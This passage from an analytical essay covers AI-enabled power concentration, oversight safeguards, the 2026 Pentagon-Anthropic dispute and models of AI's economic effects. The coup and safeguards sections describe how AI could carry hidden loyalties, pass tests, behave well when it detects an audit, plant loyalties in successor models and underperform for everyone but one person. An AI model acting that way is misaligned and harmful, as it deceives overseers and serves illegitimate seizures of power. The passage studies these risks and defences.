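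Backlog figures can mislead as well. A backlog shrinks when an institution resolves cases, but also when people give up on complaining or staff reject cases unread. If STOC's reviewers used the talks to turn away hundreds of papers, the conference would clear its backlog on time without anyone checking the proofs. It is therefore worth having someone with enough time re-examine a small random sample of closed cases each quarter.

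## Keeping power from concentrating

Courts and legislatures that cannot keep up with AI cannot check the people who control it. Those in power have also always needed other people's cooperation, which limits what they can do. Governments need soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, and workers, who pay taxes. Companies need staff, who can strike, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI does all these jobs, governments and companies no longer need that cooperation.

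A simplified calculation shows how much the need for many helpers has protected against plots to seize power. Suppose a plot requires *n* helpers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power *n*: about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 helpers, 37 per cent for 100, and 90 per cent for 10. Real helpers are not independent, because plotters pick people they trust and one refusal can embolden others. But the pattern suggests that a plot's chance of escaping exposure could rise from almost zero to more than one in three while people still held a tenth of the posts. Filling the other posts with copies of one AI model would not restore the protection, since copies with the same training tend to make the same choice.

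In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that bureaucracy will become truly post-human, even with artificial general intelligence. If they are right, every ministry will keep some people who can object. That is reassuring only if enough of them remain in posts where an objection would stop something.

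### Sudden seizure

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could take over a state using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. It considers heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies most likely to attempt this. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Three risk factors could change that: AI workforces openly loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

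AI systems could become openly loyal to particular leaders without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising and the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. The head of state is the lawful commander-in-chief, so a demand for obedience sounds reasonable, and the generals are in a hurry. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders that soldiers might have refused. Something similar could happen inside an AI company if managers reject ethical limits on the AI systems working as engineers because the limits slow the work down.

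A secretly loyal AI would act like a spy, but one compromised system could supply a whole workforce. Suppose a chief executive replaces his engineers with AI that obeys him. He tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. The armed forces later buy drones that run on a descendant of those models, and the drones pass every test and show no sign of their loyalty until he gives them an order. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. As of 2025, such deception was crude, easy to find and laborious to create, so it would have been very hard to slip into a leading model unnoticed. The danger grows if AI does that work and no engineers remain to notice. Auditors might still catch it, but they would need AI about as capable as the company's own, and access to the model's internals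 and training data.

Exclusive access means that a few people control capabilities far beyond everyone else's. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. An executive who diverted 1 per cent of that capacity would have the equivalent of 50 to 500 million workers. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, 1 per cent would still equal at least 50,000 workers.

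Fewer companies could have access to the most capable AI as training costs rise, if one company automates its research before the others, or if a government merges the leading projects. Access could also narrow to fewer people within a company. A company has good reason to restrict staff access to dangerous capabilities, but its chief executive can demand an exemption, and once AI does the research, few employees need the best models. The risk factors can also reinforce one another. An AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person can build secret loyalties into other models, and a secretly loyal model can underperform for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its full capabilities.

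A plotter with these advantages could order loyal military AI to seize the capital, hack the state's autonomous weapons, or secretly build new ones. The plotter would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened. An elected leader could proceed more quietly, using AI to find legal loopholes, spread disinformation and enforce the law selectively against opponents.

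Most military routes to seizing power require large numbers of fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called frontier AI too unreliable to power them. Building a secret force requires a long lead over rivals, which is harder to gain when developers compete. Replacing officials with AI that never refuses orders requires neither, and AI can already do a good deal of office work. This is probably the nearer danger, and the harder one to recognise, because a leader need never do anything that looks like a coup.

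### Slow loss of leverage

Most people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper of that name. People control large institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible form of control, because institutions rely on people to function and so have to take some account of what they need. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to fund schools and hospitals whoever wins the election. Once AI replaces those workers, the government no longer has that reason, and people can influence it only by voting.

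Each step toward automation can make sense for whoever takes it. A firm automates because its competitors have, a ministry because AI answers letters faster, and a newspaper because readers like the result. The changes then reinforce one another. Automated firms have more money to spend on media and lobbying, which influence the rules on further automation.

Forethought compares the effect on government to the "resource curse", in which states that live on oil revenue become less accountable because they do not depend on their citizens' taxes. In an invented example, a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from workers and their spending. A decade later it collects 200, with 40 from workers and most of the rest from AI companies, and it has tripled its benefit payments. Growth, revenue and household incomes all look healthy, and elections take place on time. But a general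 strike would now cost the government 20 per cent of its revenue, down from 80 per cent, and the remaining 160 units would exceed its entire former revenue.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and similar ones for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is fair because angry voters could block datacentres and economic turmoil might cut off their funding. But an interruption would help only if people used it to rebuild their leverage, because the AI already in place would keep working.

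Voters could also see the problem coming and force a response while they still have influence, as Barak expects. But the indicators that governments usually watch would give no warning, so voters would need good information from elsewhere. Hadshar argues, in an interview that Qureshi summarised, that AI could erode people's ability to understand the world while increasing inequality. She thinks these gradual changes could be as dangerous as a deliberate power grab. They would also make a power grab easier. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that a small group with a huge AI workforce could seize existing institutions or grow so rich that the institutions became obsolete. A population without economic leverage would struggle to resist either.

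### Local political institutions

*An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) ties the loss of leverage to a particular kind of job. Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, distinguishes networkers, who could work from home during the Covid pandemic, from caretakers, who had to go out. Networkers receive digital information, apply their knowledge to it and send out more, and many of them guide decisions in large organisations. Caretakers look after things and people in a particular place.

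In the nineteenth century, motors replaced human muscle, but electric communication made human brains more useful, and in the twentieth century a growing share of people worked with information in large organisations. Myerson suggests that this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse this trend, because it can learn these jobs from enough examples of experts doing them. Administration would then cost less, which would favour larger organisations with fewer people in charge. Head offices have also had to leave many decisions to local managers, because only they knew the local conditions. AI that gathers and processes this knowledge makes it easier for head offices to decide everything themselves.

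Myerson (2024) wants to reinforce the local foundations of national politics. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, he argues that successful states keep a working relationship between national and local politics. A national government needs agents who put the state above their local ties to hold a large territory together. But it also needs investment from people with local roots who trust the state to protect them. AI could upset this balance by supplying the national government with any number of loyal agents, leaving it less reason to bargain with local leaders.

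An elected mayor with her own budget, staff and police gives people somewhere to organise against an unlawful national order. She offers much less protection if the national government pays for her administration or runs the AI that does its work. To follow Myerson's advice, a country could start by ensuring that cities and regions buy and control their own AI systems.

Myerson calls current predictions about AI's social impact informed speculation, and he links office work to democracy only tentatively. AI might also strengthen small councils by giving them legal and financial expertise that they could never afford before. Caretakers would keep their bargaining power longest, because robots lag behind software, but they may eventually lose it too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, although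 robots would first have to match human skill.

### What to measure

Wealth and market share reveal only part of the problem. Someone monitoring concentration also needs to know who could act without anyone else's consent.

| What to measure | Latest public reading | Reading that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers and their shares of computing power | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had the strongest public models in December 2026 | One developer pulls far ahead, or a government merges the leaders |
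| Delay between internal use and public release | At least two months for Anthropic's Mythos class of models in 2026 | The delay grows while AI research speeds up |
| People who can use the best models without safeguards or logs | No regular figures | Only a few executives or officials can |
| People who can instruct government and military AI, and whose approval they need | No regular figures | One person can direct enough military AI for a coup |
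| AI available to courts, legislatures and the press | A 2025 agreement covered all three branches of the US government | Overseers use weaker models than the bodies they oversee |
| Share of public revenue that depends on workers | National tax statistics | The share falls steadily while total revenue rises |

A standard index of concentration adds up the squares of the developers' percentage shares. The index is 2,000 if five developers each have 20 per cent of computing power, and 4,000 if one has 60 per cent and the other four have 10 per cent each. The index doesn't measure concentration inside a company, so it needs to be paired with a measure of who uses the computing power. Forethought wants developers to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and to publish a redacted version of this information.

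The delay before a model's public release also needs care. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Anthropic's staff had the model before April, so the full delay was longer than two months. A delay of fixed length matters more as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model two months ahead can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long, but if it doubles every month, the same lead means tasks four times as long.

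In the United States, legislators and judges may also depend on the executive branch for the AI they would use to check its power. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to supply all three branches was with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, which is part of the executive branch. If Congress and the courts get their AI through a contract that the executive manages, the executive can cut off their access.

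### Safeguards and how they fail

The most direct safeguard is a rule that AI must not help anyone seize power. Developers can write it into their contracts with governments and into a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Forethought proposes that AI should follow the law and refuse to plant secret loyalties, and that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Such rules are weakest in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal. Some steps towards a coup are also lawful, such as lobbying, or look harmless on their own, such as searching for software flaws, which people also do to repair them. The pattern may appear only over many sessions, so someone has to keep logs and review them.

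Audits look for hidden loyalties in a model. They require access to the company's training data and code as well as the model, which the company may refuse on commercial or security grounds. A model with a hidden loyalty may also behave well whenever it detects a test. Developers can detect later tampering with a finished model by recording a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from the model's internal numbers that changes if they are altered. But this doesn't detect a loyalty that someone planted before the fingerprint was recorded. Forethought therefore recommends that separate human teams control each stage of development and that several people review all the code, even after AI could do everything alone. These rules deliberately restore the need for human cooperation that AI would otherwise remove. They also slow development, so an executive who wanted to abolish them could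 cite the delay as a reason.

Sharing access means giving auditors, legislators and others AI as good as the developer's own, so that no small group has an overwhelming advantage. This conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing general reasoning and strategic advice as widely as possible and putting weapons research under close government oversight. Sharing fails if it comes late, because a legislature with last year's model may be unable to judge what this year's model has done.

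Buying military AI from several independent suppliers protects a government against a secret loyalty in any one of them. The protection shrinks if the suppliers build on the same underlying model or share a security flaw. Having several suppliers also makes it harder for any one company to prevent a government abuse by refusing to support it, if a competitor will sell the same service without conditions.

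Oversight bodies equipped with AI could make all these safeguards more effective. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak points out that an AI monitor can read every document, so officials cannot hide wrongdoing in the sheer volume of paperwork. An agency can also erase the monitor's memory afterwards, which makes it safer to show classified material to the monitor than to a human inspector. But a monitor can only report what it finds, so abuse will continue if the executive withholds the files or the legislature's majority chooses not to act on the report.

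A leader who wants to seize power can try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they would still help, because many people who would take an easy opportunity would not work hard to create one. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Leaders also have a reason to support strong safeguards now, since none of them knows who will be able to seize power later. These arguments are more convincing when applied to opportunists than to a determined leader with a disciplined party, who could use a war or a pandemic as an excuse to remove several safeguards at once.

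### Character and oversight

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still check them, and whether they act openly. A separate, absolute rule forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

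*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* praises the intention behind relying on a model's character but predicts that the approach will fail. Barak does not want AI to have the independence it would need to stop a power grab. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks improved civil liberties, but he would not want an AI that leaks secrets on its own judgement, and he considers it undemocratic for a company to build one. AI also lacks context, because a model in a classified facility sees only its task, while an official can go home, read the news and realise what a strange order was for. Armed forces need predictable systems, so they will press for models that refuse less. Barak would rather give strong AI to overseers, the press and ordinary citizens, and let the democratic process decide how governments use it.

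The best reply is that the constitution asks for much less than heroism. Claude may decline to take part, but the constitution for now tells it to almost never leak to outsiders. Declining requires less context than exposing a conspiracy, at least in clear cases such as an order to falsify election results. Barak's alternative also depends on the AI's character. An AI monitor that hid evidence to protect its maker, or the officials who deployed it, would be worse than no monitor, because people would trust its reports. Refusal also takes effect before the harm, whereas an investigation usually comes afterwards.

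Barak's argument is strongest for classified work. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and a developer can train a specialised model to refuse less. A model's character also protects differently than a large human staff does. If a model refuses an order, all its copies will probably refuse, which could stop a coup completely. But an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest. Oversight by people with separate information and interests guards against that failure, so it should be the main safeguard, with refusal as the second.

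The disagreement is even smaller on reporting. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, which sounds like the AI Snowden that Barak rejects. But his own monitors would also report wrongdoing, to legally appointed bodies. A legislature could reconcile the two positions by specifying which events an AI must report and to whom, so that neither the model nor its developer decides.

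### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense challenged several of these safeguards in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts with Anthropic allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

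According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit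 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that on 6 March the department gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude.

There is a serious argument that the company's position was itself a concentration of power, because the terms of an unelected company, Anthropic, limited what an elected government could do in a war. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The worry would be much greater if one company had the only adequate model, because its private rules would then work like laws that voters could not repeal.

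Anthropic's veto was weak by that standard. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Anthropic could refuse to sell for two purposes, but it could not stop the government from pursuing them. The department could buy from other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

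One argument against letting the government use AI for any lawful purpose is that existing law allows extensive surveillance. Amodei points out that agencies may already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these as easily as recordings of public conversations. A clause that permits any lawful use therefore permits this surveillance until Congress changes the law. It also lets the executive interpret the law in secret programmes, where few outsiders could object.

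Hegseth's response to the refusal raised a second concern. He went beyond switching suppliers, which any dissatisfied customer can do, and tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, including for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If a refusal can cost that much, other suppliers will hesitate to set limits, and contract terms will stop working as a safeguard.

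The courts disagreed. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She struck down one designation and blocked the federal ban and the wider boycott. The government had first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin also noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation and was still discussing work on Anthropic's Mythos model, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

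A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Reuters reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation, and that it rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges had signalled doubts about Anthropic's case at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling AI "a fundamental black box". Her point about unpredictability applies to every frontier model, so it cannot by itself explain why the department singled out one supplier. It also supports Anthropic's argument that such models are not ready to control weapons.

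The court's deference shows how oversight can weaken in a crisis. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. Judges have good reason to be cautious in wartime, but that is when Forethought expects governments to deploy military AI with the fewest safeguards.

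Neither side had gained the kind of power that Forethought fears, because others could still check or reverse its control. The department could replace Claude within months, and Anthropic could challenge the secretary in two courts and win in one. But the government's claim deserves more concern, because a power to punish refusals reaches every supplier, whereas a customer refused by one supplier can still buy elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar point in October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the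 full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a final ruling would settle only how far the government may go in punishing a supplier, not whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select their own targets. Congress could decide both questions by passing a law that would bind every supplier and secretary of defence. Until it does, the limits will depend on what individual suppliers and secretaries agree to.

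## Judging how severe an economic shock could be

An industry can lose thousands of jobs to AI while the rest of the economy grows. How much hardship follows depends on how far the losses spread beyond the people first affected. Economic shocks come in four grades of severity, and a shock moves to the next grade only if something else goes wrong.

| Grade | What happens | What would turn it into the next grade |
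|---|---|---|
| Sectoral job shock | Some occupations or regions lose jobs or pay, while total output and employment hold up | Displaced workers cut their spending by more than everyone else increases theirs |
| Recession | Output, jobs and spending fall across the economy, usually for a year or two | So many households and firms default that banks run short of capital |
| Financial bust | Asset prices fall and lenders refuse credit even to sound firms | The government cannot borrow or tax enough to rescue banks and pay benefits |
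| Collapse | Production, public finances or basic provision fail for years | |

Most job shocks do not go beyond the first grade. A country can also reach a higher grade without passing through the one below it, since losses on AI investment could cause a financial bust before AI had replaced many workers. The United States had a severe bust in 2008, and unemployment reached 10 per cent the following year, but the government could still borrow at low interest rates and no collapse followed.

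### How losses could spread

A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, while other firms bear most of the lost sales when that worker spends less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30, so the firm saves $70. If the displaced worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of that.

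Each further task is harder to automate. A single firm stops automating when the extra difficulty costs it $66.50 a task, which is the $70 saving minus its own $3.50 of lost sales. Firms acting together would stop at $35. The firms therefore automate almost twice as much as would maximise their joint profits, even if they all foresee the problem, because each gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches a slightly more hopeful result. In its model, the same technology can lead to more than one outcome, so whether a wave of automation happens may depend partly on what firms expect others to do.

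The basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that business owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. In practice, owners consume some of it and invest much of the rest, and that investment employs people. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) credits AI investment with helping American manufacturers add jobs. Central banks can also cut interest rates when spending weakens. A recession is therefore most likely if wages fall faster than these forces can respond, or if AI investment stops while wages are falling.

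Lost wages can also reduce tax revenue, depending on what happens to output. In an invented example, a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. Out of 100 units of output, workers receive 60 and owners 40, so the government collects 24. If AI moves 15 units from workers to owners, revenue falls to about 22. If output also grows by a third, revenue rises to 29. Without that growth, revenue falls furthest if the 15 units go to an AI company abroad. The government then collects only 19.5, just as more people need benefits.

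Investors could lose money on AI if customers adopt it too slowly to pay for the datacentres, or if it works so well and becomes so cheap that competition removes the profit. Falling prices would benefit users but hurt anyone who had lent money against older chips.

Debt determines how far such losses spread. If a $100 million datacentre turns out to be worth $60 million and shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $40 million and nobody else necessarily loses money directly. If the owner borrowed $80 million, the shareholders lose their $20 million and the lenders lose another $20 million. American technology shares fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, but the recession was mild because shareholders took most of the losses. The housing crash of 2007 and 2008 hit lenders that had themselves borrowed heavily, and the recession was far deeper.

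### Korinek and Suh's model of wages

Wages can collapse even while output grows quickly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh work out when this would happen on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can.

1. All work consists of small tasks, which the model puts in order of complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little. Walking over uneven ground needs a great deal, although people find it easy.
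2. Automation moves up this order over time. Machines or people can do any task below the frontier, but only people can do the tasks above it.
3. Production needs every kind of task, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. When machines make the simple tasks cheap and plentiful, the remaining human tasks become more valuable, which raises wages.
4. Each advance also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. Early on, the gain in value is the stronger effect. Later, crowding is.
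5. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people save and build more machines. More machines make human work scarce again and push wages back up.

Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. Let *K* be the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either can do the same amount of an automated task. Labour stays scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below *K*/(*K* + *L*). Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, and nobody will pay them more than a machine would cost.

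A small example shows both sides of the race. It assumes one unit of labour, general productivity of 1, and an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, of 0.5. While labour is scarce, output is *Y* = 1/[Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²] and the wage is *Y*²(1 − Φ)², where Φ is the automated share.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
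| 60% | 4 | 4.0 | 2.56 |
| 70% | 4 | 4.7 | 1.99 |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 8 | 8.3 | 2.78 |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 16 | 17.0 | 1.00 |

With capital fixed at 4, automating another fifth of all tasks raises output by a quarter and cuts the wage by more than half. If capital instead grew to about 7.5 over the same period, the wage would stay the same, and if capital grew to 16, the wage would more than double. Once machines can do every task, the wage equals the return on a machine, however much capital the economy has.

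How long wages keep rising depends on whether there will always be work that machines can't do. If there is, it depends on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse. No advanced economy has sustained capital growth near 18 per cent, so the real limits are probably lower.

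Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year and wages grow by about 2 per cent. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before full automation. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse early, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains for humans. Capital catches up by about year nine and wages start to grow again. During the collapse, a government could not tell from wages alone whether they would recover.

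In this model, output grows by 18 per cent a year after full automation even though wages collapse. A single household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it never runs short of money. The model has no unemployment or debt, and it cannot show whether falling wages would cause a recession. In reality, wage earners often own little capital, so a fall in wages would hurt them far more than it hurts this household.

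Two extensions change the forecast for wages in opposite directions. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, rapid technological progress can lift wages again after a collapse. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Korinek, likewise finds that wages could rise or fall once machines do all the work.

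The model also suggests how AI investors could lose money even if AI succeeds. Computing power earns very high returns while it is scarce, but those returns attract investment until computing power earns no more than other capital. Anyone who borrowed expecting the early returns to last could default during an AI boom.

### The case for a milder shock

Many economists expect much smaller effects. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI could affect about 20 per cent of US work tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, productivity would rise by roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade. AI has since become much more capable than Acemoglu assumed, so his estimate of the share of tasks now looks too low. But his method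 shows why AI can perform impressively on some tasks and still barely change the economy as a whole.

Technology also creates new work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987. They found only about half as many new tasks as automated ones from 1987 to 2017. The consultancy McKinsey expects new jobs to outnumber automated ones over the next decade. Even so, its *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation, depending on the pace of automation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

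Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs offer lasting protection from automation, because they think a new occupation mostly recombines old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI model was a new job, but it involved describing a goal, drafting text and judging the result, all of which people did before. If AI can do each of those things, it can do the new job from the day it appears. The historical record is reassuring only if people keep some abilities that AI lacks, or if customers and lawmakers insist that a human do the work.

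Slow adoption is a stronger argument for expecting a mild shock in the next few years, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Predictions of mass job loss also have a poor record. Anthropic's study of labour market impacts cites a prominent analysis that rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. That is a good reason to distrust lists of "exposed" occupations, though AI, unlike offshoring, improves from month to month.

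### What earlier shocks show about speed

The automation of American telephone exchanges is one of the closest precedents, because a machine eliminated most jobs in an occupation. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, which eliminated about 2 per cent of all jobs for that group.

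Later cohorts of young women were just as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. But ten years later, the telephone operators themselves were more likely than similar women to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation. Although each city switched to automatic exchanges suddenly, the country took decades, so other work had time to expand. The episode suggests that an economy can absorb the sudden loss of one type of entry-level job, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if secretarial and restaurant jobs disappeared in the same years.

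Competition from China hit many more places at once. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate its growing competitiveness, because American demand could also affect imports. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) put the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, although economists still dispute the scale.

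That is less than 2 per cent of US employment, spread over 12 years, but the losses still came too fast for the places they hit. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment there remained depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off. Few people had moved away. The method compares harder-hit places with others, so it can't measure gains shared by the whole country. It also doesn't show how the same imports would have affected these places if spread over 30 years.

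A slow transition can also hurt workers. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, combined existing estimates of British output and wages during the Industrial Revolution. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen explains the early lag in wages much as Korinek and Suh might: new technology raised the demand for capital, and wages caught up only after decades of investment out of profits. Other historians' wage series show faster growth before 1840, and national averages cannot prove what caused the lag. Still, the episode shows that the number of years alone is a poor measure of a transition's speed, because even sixty years was too short when capital accumulated so slowly.

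The collapse after the Soviet Union ended is a useful benchmark for the worst grade. Russia's official output fell by about 40 per cent between 1991 and 1998, roughly ten times the fall in US output in the recession after 2007. Wages went unpaid for months, and male life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. This happened because the planning system, trade between the Soviet republics and the state itself broke down together, not because of automation. It suggests how much has to fail before a shock becomes a collapse.

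Researchers still dispute whether rapid reform in post-communist countries killed people. In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) studied working-age men in 25 countries from 1989 to 2002. They found that death rates rose about 13 per cent more in countries that had privatised at least a quarter of their large state firms within two years. The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the link disappeared if they allowed a short delay before privatisation affected deaths, or accounted for each country's existing trend. They found no link across Russian regions either. Other economists blame the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, which had postponed many deaths.

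Azarova and colleagues (2017) later compared 20 Russian towns that each depended on one industry. After adjusting for drinking, smoking and poverty, they found that working-age men were 13 per cent more likely to die in the towns that privatised fast than in those that privatised slowly. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole countries, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 per cent, and the fast towns may have differed in other ways. Rapid privatisation probably did some harm, but how much is uncertain.

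### What the labour data show

By late 2026 the clearest change in the United States was in office work. In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the campaign group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers were mostly choosing not to hire rather than laying people off.

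The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, unlike the fall of 700,000, which amounts to about 2 per cent. The researchers also warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. But in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

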